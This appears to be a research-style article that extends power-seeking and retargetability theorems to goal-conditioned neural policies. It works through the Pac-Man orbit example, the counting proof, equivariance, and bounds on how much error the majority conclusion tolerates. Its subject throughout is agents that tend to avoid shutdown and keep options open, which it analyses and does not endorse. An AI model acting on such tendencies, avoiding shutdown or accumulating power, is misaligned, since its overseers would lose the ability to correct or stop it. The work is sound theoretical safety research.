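# Do power-seeking theorems hold for neural policies that are only approximately retargetable?

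## Goal-conditioned policies and the retargetability theorem

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about what artificial agents tend to do across a wide range of possible goals. Most of them conclude roughly that, in environments with a certain kind of symmetry, most goals lead an agent to stay active and keep its options open, because an agent that has shut down can achieve almost nothing it might have wanted. The theorems formalize instrumental convergence, the older informal idea that some intermediate aims, such as survival and resources, help with nearly any final aim, so many different agents will pursue them.

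The proofs cover idealized decision rules, but researchers train neural networks. Some of these networks, called goal-conditioned policies, take the goal as an input that a user can change from one run to the next. They seem well suited to the theorems because one can vary the goal and count where the agent ends up. However, a trained network follows its goals imperfectly, and the proofs rely on exact counts.

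### A network that takes its goal as an input

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in its current state. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input. In the notation of *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024), it is $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. The same network is used for every goal, so a user can redirect the agent by changing $g$ without changing the network's weights.

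Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks of this kind on nine simulated tasks. In several, a four-legged robot has to walk to a commanded position in a maze. The network includes a learned goal encoder, which turns the robot's current position and the target position into vectors called embeddings. The policy receives the direction and distance from the first embedding to the second, along with the robot's physical state (its velocities and body configuration).

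The method uses embeddings because differences in raw coordinates ignore walls. If the target lies just behind a wall, the difference points straight into the wall, whereas an encoder trained on the robot's own walks can reflect the route around it. The encoder is trained to pick, from a batch, the state and action that came before a position the robot reached later in the same run. Since the robot always ends up somewhere, the network can learn from its runs even while the robot hardly ever reaches the commanded target.

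The resulting agent entered the target region of a large maze in 29.9% of test episodes, compared with 18.3% for an earlier method that fed the policy raw coordinates. In a simple U-shaped maze the figures were 55.0% and 40.8%, and in the hardest maze 16.1% and 12.2%. The network clearly responds to its goal, but in the larger mazes it misses it most of the time.

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) trains the goal encoder jointly with the policy, using only the objective of predicting the right action. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) gives agents commanded goals but no rewards or demonstrations, and finds that much deeper networks improve performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task.

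In the theorems, a goal is broader than a commanded position. It assigns a number to every outcome the agent could bring about, with higher numbers for better outcomes. "Walk to position 7" becomes the list with 1 at position 7 and 0 everywhere else.

### What "power" means in these theorems

In ordinary speech power often means power over other people. The theorems use a different sense, which their authors take from philosophy: power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper that appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, turned this into a number. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among finitely many states, each action leads to a next state with known probabilities, and a reward function $R$ pays the agent for each state it visits. A discount rate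 $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Write $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ for the most discounted reward that any policy can collect starting from state $s$. The power of $s$ is then an average over many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front keeps the quantity finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

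Suppose, for example, that every state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. From a state with no exit, the agent collects the same reward forever, so the state's power is the average reward, 1/2. If the agent can either stay put or move to a neighbour and stay there, it chooses the state with the higher reward. The higher of the two rewards averages 2/3, so the first state's power is 2/3. If the agent can visit the neighbour but cannot stay there, the first state's power is between these values and approaches 7/12 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

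An action seeks power, relative to some alternative, when it leads on average to states with more power. An agent that seeks power in this sense may simply be putting itself in the best position to help humanity or save the whales, if those are its goals, as Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Turner and colleagues wrote that they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats power and instrumental convergence in a more general decision-theoretic framework, and argues that results about them are more likely to predict the behaviour of future agents if those agents will have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power.

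The main theorem of Turner and colleagues concerns agents that maximize their long-run average reward. Suppose an agent could settle into either of two sets of long-run behaviours, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Suppose also that the two sets share no states with the remaining behaviours that matter. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements make the larger set optimal as make the smaller set optimal. A corollary is that such agents tend not to end up in any particular state where they could remain forever. Shutdown is usually such a state, with no way out, so these agents must tend to avoid entering it.

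These results all assume optimal policies. The paper acknowledges this, notes that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and calls for future work on suboptimal policies and on sets of behaviours that are only "almost similar".

### Rearranging a goal: the Pac-Man orbit

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. Its running example is the video game Pac-Man, reduced to a single choice. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him immediately. If he goes right, he survives and can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes fall into two option sets. $A$ contains only the ghost, and $B$ contains the cherry and the apple, which he can reach only by staying alive.

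A goal is a list of three values, in the order ghost, cherry, apple. Take the goal (10, 5, 0). An agent that maximizes value goes to the ghost. Now swap the values of ghost and cherry, which gives (5, 10, 0), and the same agent goes for the cherry. Swap ghost and apple in the original goal instead and the result is (0, 5, 10), for which the agent takes the apple. Changing a goal by permuting its values in this way, so that the choice moves from $A$ to $B$, is retargeting. The set of all goals obtainable from one goal by permuting its values is that goal's orbit. With three distinct values the orbit has six members:

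| Goal (ghost, cherry, apple) | Best outcome | Option set | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | ghost | A | starting point |
| 5, 10, 0 | cherry | B | from (10, 5, 0), swap ghost and cherry |
| 0, 5, 10 | apple | B | from (10, 5, 0), swap ghost and apple |
| 10, 0, 5 | ghost | A | from (10, 5, 0), swap cherry and apple |
| 0, 10, 5 | cherry | B | from (10, 0, 5), swap ghost and cherry |
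| 5, 0, 10 | apple | B | from (10, 0, 5), swap ghost and apple |

Four goals lead to a fruit and two lead to the ghost. Each goal that leads to the ghost gives rise to two that lead to a fruit, and these two pairs do not overlap. The theorem generalizes this counting argument.

### The definitions

Let $\theta$ be a goal and $\Theta$ the set of goals under consideration. Turner and Tadepalli call $\theta$ a "parameter", since it could be any setting that steers a decision. Let $f(A \mid \theta)$ and $f(B \mid \theta)$ be the probabilities that an agent with goal $\theta$ ends up in $A$ and in $B$, respectively. A goal favours $B$ when $f(B \mid \theta) > f(A \mid \theta)$, and favours $A$ when the inequality is reversed.

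The weaker definition is simple retargetability. The agent is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is one permutation $\phi$ that takes every goal favouring $A$ to a goal favouring $B$. In symbols, for all $\theta$ in $\Theta$,

$$f(B \mid \theta) < f(A \mid \theta) \;\Rightarrow\; f(A \mid \phi\cdot\theta) < f(B \mid \phi\cdot\theta).$$

This already guarantees that in every orbit at least as many goals favour $B$ as favour $A$.

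The stronger definition asks for $n$ permutations $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$, which may differ from one orbit to another, and puts three requirements on them:

- *Switching.* Every one of the $n$ permutations turns every $A$-favouring goal in the orbit into a $B$-favouring goal.
- *Admissibility.* The permuted goals still belong to $\Theta$. If the set of goals excludes some rearrangements, the permutations may not lead there.
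- *Distinctness.* Two different permutations never produce the same goal, even when they start from two different $A$-favouring goals.

Turner and Tadepalli give an example that shows why the theorem needs distinctness. Take the values 1, 2 and 3 over the same three outcomes, and a contrived agent that goes to the ghost under the goals (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1) and to a fruit under the other three. Under each of the first three goals, swapping the ghost's value with either fruit's value moves the agent from the ghost to a fruit, so each goal has two working swaps. But the orbit still splits three to three, because the six retargetings land on only three distinct goals, each reached twice.

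### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.6 of the paper states that if an agent is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ by $n$ permutations, then in every orbit at least $n$ times as many goals favour $B$ as favour $A$. We call this the majority conclusion. The proof is a short counting argument.

For any goal, let $O_A$ be the set of goals in its orbit that favour $A$, and $O_B$ the set that favour $B$. If not every rearrangement is allowed, the orbit is restricted to $\Theta$. For each permutation $\phi_i$, let $\phi_i \cdot O_A$ be the set obtained by applying $\phi_i$ to every goal in $O_A$.

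Every goal in $\phi_i \cdot O_A$ is a rearrangement of the goal at the start, so by admissibility it is still in the orbit, and by switching it favours $B$. Hence each $\phi_i \cdot O_A$ lies inside $O_B$, and so does their union:

$$|O_B| \;\ge\; \Big|\bigcup_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i\cdot O_A\Big|.$$

By distinctness no goal belongs to two of these sets, so the size of the union is the sum of the sizes:

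$$\Big|\bigcup_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i\cdot O_A\Big| \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_i\cdot O_A|.$$

Finally, a permutation can be undone, so it never sends two different goals to the same place, and each $\phi_i \cdot O_A$ has exactly as many members as $O_A$. The sum is therefore $n\,|O_A|$, and

$$|O_B| \;\ge\; n\,|O_A|.$$

That completes the proof. Therefore, at least a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of every orbit either favours $B$ or is tied. For Pac-Man, $n = 2$, so the bound is two thirds. The actual fraction is four goals out of six, so the bound can be tight.

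The argument does not involve optimality, rewards or even agents. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a six-position dial, where position 1 sends Pac-Man to the ghost and every other position saves him. Swapping position 1 with each of the other five gives five distinct retargetings, and the saving positions outnumber the fatal one by five to one. The requirements apply only to goals that favour $A$, so an agent that never favours $A$ satisfies them trivially, regardless of how it responds to its goals. An agent that always goes to the ghost violates them, since no rearrangement of its goal changes its behaviour.

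### Where the *n* retargetings come from

One can check every position of a dial, but nobody can list all the goals of a realistic agent, so the paper gives a shortcut that depends on the options themselves. Say that $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$ if there are $n$ relabellings of outcomes, each of which only swaps pairs, where the $i$-th turns $A$ into a subset $B_i$ of $B$ and leaves the other copies unchanged. In the Pac-Man example, $B$ contains two copies of $A$, one through the ghost–cherry swap and one through the ghost–apple swap.

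Suppose further that the agent's choice depends only on how much its goal values each available option, and not on what the option happens to be called. Then relabelling the outcomes and the goal together changes nothing: $f(X \mid \theta) = f(\phi_i\cdot X \mid \phi_i\cdot\theta)$ for any set of options $X$, provided that the swap leaves the full menu of options intact. Switching now follows from a chain of comparisons. If $\theta$ favours $A$, then

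$$f(A \mid \phi_i\cdot\theta) = f(B_i \mid \theta) \le f(B \mid \theta) < f(A \mid \theta) = f(B_i \mid \phi_i\cdot\theta) \le f(B \mid \phi_i\cdot\theta).$$

The two equalities follow from the relabelling rule, which works in both directions because a swap is its own inverse. The two weak inequalities hold because $B_i$ is a subset of $B$, so an agent is at least as likely to pick from $B$ as from $B_i$. The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption that $\theta$ favours $A$. Together, these steps show that $\phi_i\cdot\theta$ favours $B$. A similar argument proves distinctness.

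Turner and Tadepalli use this to cover a long list of decision rules at once:

- maximizing expected value, as in the 2021 theorems;
- minimizing it;
- Boltzmann choice, which picks options with probability proportional to the exponential of their value;
- satisficing, which picks at random among options above a threshold;
- quantilizing, which picks at random from the top fraction of options;
- drawing a few options at random and taking the best.

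In the Pac-Man orbit, these rules reach the same majority in different ways. A maximizer and a minimizer each choose a fruit under four of the six goals, though not the same four. A Boltzmann agent with temperature 1 chooses a fruit with probability at least 0.993 under four goals and with probability 0.007 under the other two. A satisficer that accepts anything worth 3 or more always takes a fruit under two goals and is indifferent between $A$ and $B$ under the other four. It never favours the ghost, so the conclusion holds here too, though somewhat trivially.

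The size of $n$ depends on the ratio of the larger set of options to the smaller. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player explores a temple full of traps, the opening move offers five actions. For an agent that takes the best-valued action, comparing four of the actions with the fifth gives $n = 4$. If the goal instead assigns values to what appears on the screen after 1,000 steps, $n$ is at least the ratio of possible screens outside the first room to those inside it, rounded down. There are vastly more screens outside, so a maximizer will leave the room under the overwhelming majority of such goals.

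The two calculations can also give opposite results. Suppose that "down" is the only opening move that keeps the player alive. Under most goals that assign values to moves, an agent will choose a different move and die, but under most goals that assign values to final outcomes, it will choose "down". Whether most goals lead to power-seeking therefore depends on what the goals are about, and goals about outcomes are the ones that matter for safety. Turner and Tadepalli similarly note that an agent that picks a destination at random and then travels there will usually have to survive the journey, but that this doesn't tell us whether an agent that presses buttons at random will survive.

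### From decision rules to a trained network

In the settings Turner and Tadepalli mainly had in mind, the goal is a reward function used in training. Retargeting means training a new agent with a different reward, so retargetability is a property of the training process. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input, so retargeting means running the same weights on a permuted goal, and retargetability is a property of the trained network. The theorem applies in the same way, because it requires only a function from goals to choices.

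Suppose, for example, that the robot's maze has $d$ positions, one of which is a pit it cannot leave. Let $A$ be the pit and $B$ all the other positions. The orbit of any single-position command consists of the $d$ commands "go to position $i$", one for each position. A robot that always went where it was told would end up in the pit under one command and elsewhere under the other $d-1$. Swapping the pit with each of the other positions gives $d-1$ distinct retargetings, so $n = d-1$. For goals this simple, the theorem implies little more than that most positions are not the pit. It is more informative for goals that assign values to many outcomes at once, where the command does not specify the best option.

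Thorstad objects to the whole approach, arguing that facts about rearranged goals are "motivationally inert" because an agent acts on the goal it has, and how it would have behaved under other goals tells us little about what it will do. This objection is strong against a claim about a single agent with a fixed goal, but weaker against a goal-conditioned network, because the same network can receive the rearranged goals as commands. The majority conclusion then describes a share of possible commands, not how often anyone issues them.

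*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) assumes that an agent learns a fixed goal during training, and shows that the agent can be retargeted away from shutdown without changing the rewards it received on the training data. The paper compares goals that training could have produced, which leaves open what happens when a network is given its goal as an input and follows it only partly.

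Turner and Tadepalli conjectured a related result about sequences of decision rules that converge, goal by goal, to a rule for which the majority conclusion holds. They expected that, under mild conditions, every rule far enough along such a sequence also satisfies the majority conclusion with the same $n$. They did not prove this, and the result would not give a bound on how close a rule must be to the limit. A trained network is also a single fixed rule, with no guarantee that it comes late in such a sequence.

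The maze robot missed its target in about 70% of episodes in the large maze. Missing the target does not by itself put the robot in $A$, but it breaks the relabelling rule that the chain of comparisons above depends on. Does the majority conclusion still hold when retargeting is only approximate?

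## What the theorem requires of a trained network

The answer depends on what "approximate" means. The theorem requires only that the preference between $A$ and $B$ flips when the goal is permuted. The chain of comparisons above starts from a stronger assumption, that relabelling the outcomes and the goal together leaves every choice probability unchanged. That assumption is one way to prove that an agent is retargetable, but a network can violate it at every goal and still be exactly retargetable.

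### Three strengths of symmetry

The strongest condition is exact symmetry, $f(X \mid \theta) = f(\phi\cdot X \mid \phi\cdot\theta)$. Turner and Tadepalli prove in lemma B.11 that it holds for every decision rule that depends only on the expected values of the options. There is no particular reason to expect a trained network to satisfy it. For example, a network playing Pac-Man would have to reach a distant cherry, when the cherry is best, exactly as often as it reaches an adjacent ghost when the ghost is best.

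A weaker condition, which the paper calls increasing under joint permutation, replaces the equals sign with "at most". For the swap $\phi_i$ that carries $A$ to its copy $B_i$, this gives

$$f(A \mid \theta) \le f(B_i \mid \phi_i\cdot\theta).$$

The theorem requires that when the goal is moved to each copy of $A$, the network reaches that copy at least as reliably as it reached $A$. A bias towards $B$ does not violate this requirement.

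The inequality allows such a bias because it applies only to $A$, so a network that never picks $A$ satisfies it at every goal. If the inequality held for every option set $X$ and every goal, it would rule the bias out. Each $\phi_i$ is a swap, so applying it twice changes nothing. Using the inequality twice would then give $f(X \mid \theta) \le f(\phi_i\cdot X \mid \phi_i\cdot\theta) \le f(X \mid \theta)$, and both would have to be equalities.

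The inequality for $A$ alone, required only at goals that favour $A$, is often enough for the majority conclusion. Suppose $A$ and $B$ together cover every outcome, the copies $B_1, \dots, B_n$ do not overlap, and the permuted goals are admissible. Under a goal that favours $A$, the probability of $A$ is then above 1/2. By the inequality, the probability of $B_i$ under the permuted goal is also above 1/2, so that goal favours $B$, as the switching requirement demands. The permuted goals are also distinct, because if two different swaps led to the same goal, two non-overlapping copies would each have probability above 1/2 under it, which is impossible.

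Retargetability is even weaker, because it doesn't depend on how strongly the network prefers one set to the other. The table shows four hypothetical Pac-Man networks on the orbit of (10, 5, 0). In the first row, misses divide evenly between the other two outcomes. In the other rows, every miss on a fruit ends at the ghost.

| Network | Reaches ghost when ghost is best | Reaches cherry when cherry is best | Reaches apple when apple is best | Goals favouring fruit / ghost |
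|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly symmetric | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4 / 2 |
| One-sided | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4 / 2 |
| Retargetable only | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 4 / 2 |
| Not retargetable | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2 / 4 |

The third network is far better at reaching the ghost than at reaching fruit, but its majority is the same as the symmetric network's. The fourth differs from it only in being 15 points worse at reaching apples, which puts the apple goals below 50% and reverses the majority.

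### How a network breaks each requirement

The switching requirement can fail because of a single goal. Take the maze robot again, with 100 positions, one of them a pit. Suppose it cuts a corner and falls into the pit when told to go to position 7. Two commands now lead to the pit and 98 lead elsewhere, but all 99 swaps that worked before fail. Swapping the pit with position 7 turns "go to the pit" into "go to position 7", which also ends in the pit. The other 98 swaps leave "go to position 7" unchanged, so it still favours $A$.

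However, the definition allows any permutations, not only those swaps. We can choose 49 permutations that each move both bad commands at once, with no two leading to the same command. The robot is therefore retargetable with $n = 49$ instead of 99. This roughly halves the guaranteed ratio, although the share of commands that avoid the pit falls only from 99% to 98%.

Admissibility can fail even for a perfect agent. If Pac-Man may receive only the goals (10, 5, 0), (10, 0, 5) and (5, 10, 0), a maximizer goes to the ghost under two of the three, because most of the swaps that would send him to a fruit lead to goals outside the set. For a trained network, the allowed set depends on what its input can express and, in practice, on which goals people give it. The maze robot accepts positions, not lists of values over many outcomes, and a permutation that sends an open position to a point inside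 a wall produces a command the robot cannot carry out.

Restricting the set of commands can also raise $n$. If nobody may command position 7, one remaining command leads to the pit and 98 do not, so $n$ rises from 49 to 98. The theorem then no longer covers position 7.

Distinctness fails in a less obvious way. The contrived agent splits its orbit three to three. The goals that lead it to the ghost, such as (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3), are the same cycle of numbers started at different points, and the other three goals follow the cycle in the opposite direction. Any swap reverses the direction and so changes the agent's choice. But swapping ghost and cherry in (1, 3, 2) gives (3, 1, 2), and so does swapping ghost and apple in (2, 1, 3), and collisions like this one rule out a twofold majority.

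The agent's choice depends on the arrangement of the values and hardly at all on their size. It goes to the ghost whether the ghost is worth 1, 2 or 3. Turner and Tadepalli trace the failure to a condition that exact symmetry would guarantee, namely that swapping the values of ghost and cherry does not make the apple less attractive. This agent violates the condition because the apple's score drops from 2 to 0 when the swap turns (3, 1, 2) into (1, 3, 2). If the scores were probabilities, the one-sided inequality would also have ruled the agent out, because the goal (3, 1, 2) would have to lead to both the cherry and the apple with certainty. A network that receives its goal as an ordered list of numbers has no built-in protection against such behaviour, though training on many goals should push against it.

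If a goal assigns zero to every outcome, permuting the values changes nothing, so the goal's orbit has a single member. The majority conclusion then holds only if the network does not favour $A$ under that goal. An exactly symmetric rule meets this condition because it breaks the tie evenly and $B$ contains more outcomes. In the paper's example, a learner chooses among five actions, four of them in $B$, and under a constant reward it chooses an action in $B$ with probability 4/5.

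A trained network has some default behaviour instead, and the default may lie in $A$. In their discussion of Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli expect that constant rewards would produce agents that never leave the first room, and they exclude such rewards by assumption. This loses little generality, because no other goal can be rearranged into a constant one, so every other orbit stays intact.

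### One set of weights for every goal

The five-action learner also shows what is lost when we move from a training process to a trained network. It tries actions for 100 rounds, mostly repeating the one that looks best and occasionally exploring another, then settles on the one with the highest estimated reward. If someone swaps the rewards of two actions, the learner starts again, with another 100 rounds to discover the change. The paper proves that it ends up with the best action with probability at least $1 - (1 - \varepsilon/4)^{100}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the exploration rate. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound is about 92%, whichever action is best.

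A goal-conditioned network with fixed weights has to respond correctly to the permuted goal without further training, using what it learned from other goals. Because all goals share the same weights, training on one can also change behaviour under another, which cannot happen when each goal has its own agent trained from scratch.

The two objects also involve different probabilities. For a training process, $f(A \mid \theta)$ averages over all the networks that training might produce. For one network, it averages only over the randomness in its actions and surroundings. So a training process can be retargetable even if the network someone deploys from it is not. Suppose every network ignores its goal, and one training run in three produces a network that always goes to the ghost, while the other runs produce networks that always go for fruit. Averaged over runs, fruit has a probability of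 2/3 under every goal, so the process is retargetable, but a third of the networks are not.

### Ignoring the goal does not prevent power-seeking

A network that always picks $A$, which Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn", is not retargetable. A network that always picks $B$ also ignores its goals completely, but it counts as retargetable for any $n$ because no goal makes it favour $A$.

The power-seeking theorems can apply even to a network that follows instructions poorly, if its default is to stay active. The definition of "retargetable" also includes agents that nobody can steer towards shutdown, although the word suggests a steerable agent.

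The maze robot from the previous experiments reached its target in about 30% of episodes in the large maze. Suppose the maze had a pit and the robot obeyed "go to the pit" at the same rate. If it ended up elsewhere in the other 70% of those episodes, it would favour $B$ even when told to enter the pit. If it also fell in less than half the time under every other command, it would never favour $A$. But if it usually failed by falling into the pit, it would favour $A$ under every command with the same 30% success rate.

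### Building symmetry into the network

Rather than hoping that training produces the right symmetry, designers can build some of it into the network. A network is equivariant under a transformation, such as a rotation, if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way. Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, did this for simulated robot arms that reach for, push and pick up objects on a table. They show that if the physics and the rewards are unchanged by a rotation $r$, then the optimal goal-conditioned policy satisfies

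$$\pi^*(r s, r g) = r\,\pi^*(s, g).$$

That is, rotating both the situation and the goal rotates the action.

Their goal encoder follows the same rule. It outputs groups of eight numbers, one for each of eight evenly spaced rotations, and rotating the goal shifts the numbers cyclically within each group. The state-action encoder behaves the same way, so rotating the state, action and goal together shifts both embeddings in step and leaves their similarity score unchanged. The resulting agents learned from less experience than the unconstrained versions.

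Retargeting, by contrast, changes the goal but not the starting situation. The two coincide only if the rotation leaves the starting situation unchanged. Suppose a robot stands at the centre of a ring of eight exits, one of which drops into a pit, and the run ends at the first exit it reaches. Rotating the goal by one step then rotates the exit probabilities by one step. Over the eight rotated versions of a goal, the pit's probability equals each exit's original probability once. These add up to 1, so the pit's probability can exceed one half in at most one version, and the other seven then favour $B$.

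A goal that gives the eight exits different values has $8! = 40{,}320$ rearrangements, which the rotations divide into 5,040 groups of eight. The ratio is at least seven to one in each group, and therefore in the whole orbit. The rotations are only eight of the 40,320 permutations, but they give the same guarantee that the seven swaps would.

*Natural Abstraction* (2023), a forum post about when different agents would come to use the same concepts, relies on parts of the power-seeking theory. In a comment on the power-seeking results, its author reported that these parts seemed to work just as well with an arbitrary subgroup (a smaller collection of permutations closed under combining and undoing) in place of the full set of permutations. This is plausible because, as the ring shows, the subgroup only has to carry $A$ to enough different places in $B$.

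The usual symmetries do not swap shutdown with the active outcomes. Rotating a workspace turns one arm position into another, but it never turns a switched-off robot into a working one. So if $A$ is shutdown, a perfectly rotation-equivariant network can still fail to be retargetable from $A$ to the active outcomes. The network would have to learn the swaps between them, and it may not.

### When the symmetry is only approximate

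Even where a symmetry is relevant, the environment may not have it. An equivariant network makes matching choices, but an obstacle on one side of the room can lead those choices to different outcomes, which are what the theorem counts. In *Approximate Equivariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Bhatt and colleagues (2024) measure how far a function $h$ departs from symmetry at an input $x$ by its equivariance error, $\lVert h(r x) - r\,h(x)\rVert$, the distance between the results of applying a transformation $r$ before $h$ and after it. A function is approximately equivariant if this error stays below some threshold for every transformation in the group, and partially equivariant if it does so for only some of them.

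They also bound the effect of small asymmetries in the environment on an optimal agent. Suppose a transformation changes the reward by at most $\epsilon_R$ and the distribution over next states by at most $\epsilon_P$. Then the value of any action in any state differs from the value of its transformed counterpart by at most

$$\alpha = \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma\,\rho\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\rho$ depends on how much the optimal values vary between states. With identical dynamics, a reward mismatch of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 1, a hundred times the mismatch. Each option's value can move by up to $\alpha$, so the order of two options can reverse only if their values were within $2\alpha$ of each other.

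In the experiments, an exactly equivariant network and an approximately equivariant one did about equally well in some nearly symmetric environments. On Cartpole, a task of controlling a pole hinged to a cart, they scored 881 and 876. On Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, the exactly equivariant network scored 522 and the approximately equivariant one 389. When gravity was tilted to break Acrobot's symmetry, the approximately equivariant network scored higher, 471 to 382. An unconstrained network scored 309 on the original Acrobot and 358 on the tilted version.

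Asymmetry in one part of an environment can affect what an agent learns elsewhere. In *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) analyse agents that repeatedly update each state's estimated value using the estimates for the states that follow it. If the agent wrongly assumes symmetry in one region, the error there spreads to the states that lead to it, and from those to others. They train two predictors of what happens next, one forced to be symmetric and one free, and drop the symmetry assumption wherever the two disagree unusually strongly. The resulting agent is asymmetric by design near an obstacle, because the right behaviour there is asymmetric.

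Equivariance error is therefore an imperfect guide to whether the theorem applies. A network can have a large error because it reaches the outcomes in $B$ more reliably than those in $A$, which the one-sided condition permits. But a small error can undo a flip if the network was almost equally likely to reach $A$ and $B$.

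## How much error the majority conclusion can absorb

The majority conclusion compares two counts, so it can hold even if a network sometimes fails to switch from $A$ to $B$. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, lists the settings where researchers have proved or measured power-seeking: optimal policies with symmetric rewards, learned goals that fit the training rewards, and small gridworld experiments. A network that follows its goals imperfectly fits none of these exactly. But the counting proof is short enough that we can track what each step loses and derive how much error the conclusion tolerates.

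### Counting failed retargetings

The proof applies each of the $n$ permutations to each goal in $O_A$, the set of goals in an orbit that favour $A$, which gives $n\,|O_A|$ retargetings. In the exact theorem, each retargeting produces a different goal, and all of these goals favour $B$.

Now suppose that a share $\delta$ of the retargetings fail. This is the failure rate. A retargeting fails if the new goal still favours $A$, if it leaves $A$ and $B$ tied, or if it lies outside the set of allowed goals. The cause could be a blurred goal embedding, a goal unlike any in training, or a plan beyond the network's ability, and the count treats them all alike. The other $(1-\delta)\,n\,|O_A|$ retargetings land in $O_B$, the goals that favour $B$, but several may land on the same goal. If at most $k$ successful retargetings share a goal, they reach at least $1/k$ as many different goals:

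$$|O_B| \;\ge\; \frac{n(1-\delta)}{k}\,|O_A|.$$

The number $k$ is the collision count. It can't exceed $n$, because a single permutation never sends two goals to the same place.

This inequality counts every goal once, although people issue some goals more often than others. Let $w(\theta)$ be the probability that the agent receives goal $\theta$, and suppose that retargeting never produces a goal more than $c$ times rarer than the original. Call $c$ the rarity factor. Adding up the weights of the successfully retargeted goals gives

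$$k\,w(O_B) \;\ge\; \sum_{\text{successes}} w(\phi_i\cdot\theta) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\sum_{\text{successes}} w(\theta) \;=\; \frac{n(1-\delta)}{c}\,w(O_A).$$

The first step holds because the sum includes each goal in $O_B$ at most $k$ times, and the second is the definition of $c$. The last is the definition of $\delta$, as long as $\delta$ counts each starting goal in proportion to its weight. Dividing by $k$,

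$$w(O_B) \;\ge\; \frac{n(1-\delta)}{k\,c}\;w(O_A).$$

Setting $\delta = 0$ and $k = c = 1$ gives the original theorem. Goals that favour $B$ are sure to outweigh those that favour $A$ as long as $\delta$ is below $1 - kc/n$.

The contrived agent with the three-to-three split has $n = 2$, no failures and $k = 2$, so the bound is one to one, which matches the split. The restricted Pac-Man may receive only (10, 5, 0), (10, 0, 5) and (5, 10, 0). Two of these goals favour the ghost, and only one of their four retargetings succeeds, so $\delta = 3/4$. The bound is then one half, which is the actual ratio, since one goal leads to a fruit and two lead to the ghost. If people tell the maze robot to enter the pit 20 times as often as they name any other position, then $c = 20$, and the majority shrinks from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

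When $n = 1$, the majority conclusion has no margin for error. Suppose a robot can end up in any of four rooms, two in $A$ and two in $B$, and each command names a room. If the robot always reaches the named room, it ends up in $A$ for two commands and in $B$ for the other two. If it takes a wrong turn on the way to one of the $B$ rooms and ends up in $A$, the split becomes three to one for $A$.

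With a large $n$, most retargetings may fail. In the earlier example of the robot with 100 positions, suppose that several commands, including "go to the pit", send the robot to the pit. The 99 retargetings still swap the pit with each of the other 99 positions.

| Commands that end in the pit | Failure rate $\delta$ | Guaranteed ratio, $n(1-\delta)$ | Share of commands that favour $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
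| 1 | 0% | 99 | 99% |
| 2 | 50.5% | 49 | 98% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 9 | 90% |
| 30 | 97.6% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 50 | 99.0% | 1 | 50% |

In every row the guaranteed ratio equals the actual one, so the bound cannot be improved in general. The second row is the robot that cuts a corner on its way to position 7. For that robot, we chose 49 new permutations by hand to restore retargetability, but the bound gives the same ratio from the original swaps.

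The failure rates look more alarming than the last column because a bad command such as "go to position 7" counts as a failure once for every swap. So a tolerance of 99% means that the network can get about half of its commands wrong, not 99% of them.

### Comparing the network with an ideal rule

It's often easier to compare the network with an ideal decision rule for which the theorem holds exactly, such as always taking the best option. Suppose the ideal rule never ties. Then at least $n/(n+1)$ of every orbit favours $B$ under that rule. Let $\eta$, the disagreement rate, be the share of the orbit on which the network and the ideal rule differ over $A$ or $B$. In the worst case, every disagreement is a goal that the ideal rule sends to $B$ and the network does not, so the share of the orbit that favours $B$ under the network is at least

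$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \eta.$$

This is more than half as long as

$$\eta \;<\; \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac12 \;=\; \frac{n-1}{2(n+1)}.$$

The tolerance is 0 for $n = 1$, one sixth for $n = 2$, 0.3 for $n = 4$ and 0.49 for $n = 99$. It stays below one half for every $n$, because a network that gets half of the orbit wrong can always lose the majority. The last row of the table shows the limit for $n = 99$, where 49 of the 100 commands go to the pit when they shouldn't.

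The Pac-Man orbit has only six goals, so $\eta$ changes in steps of one sixth. A single wrong answer can turn a four-to-two majority into a tie. The hypothetical network that reached the apple only 40% of the time had two wrong answers, which reversed the majority to two against four.

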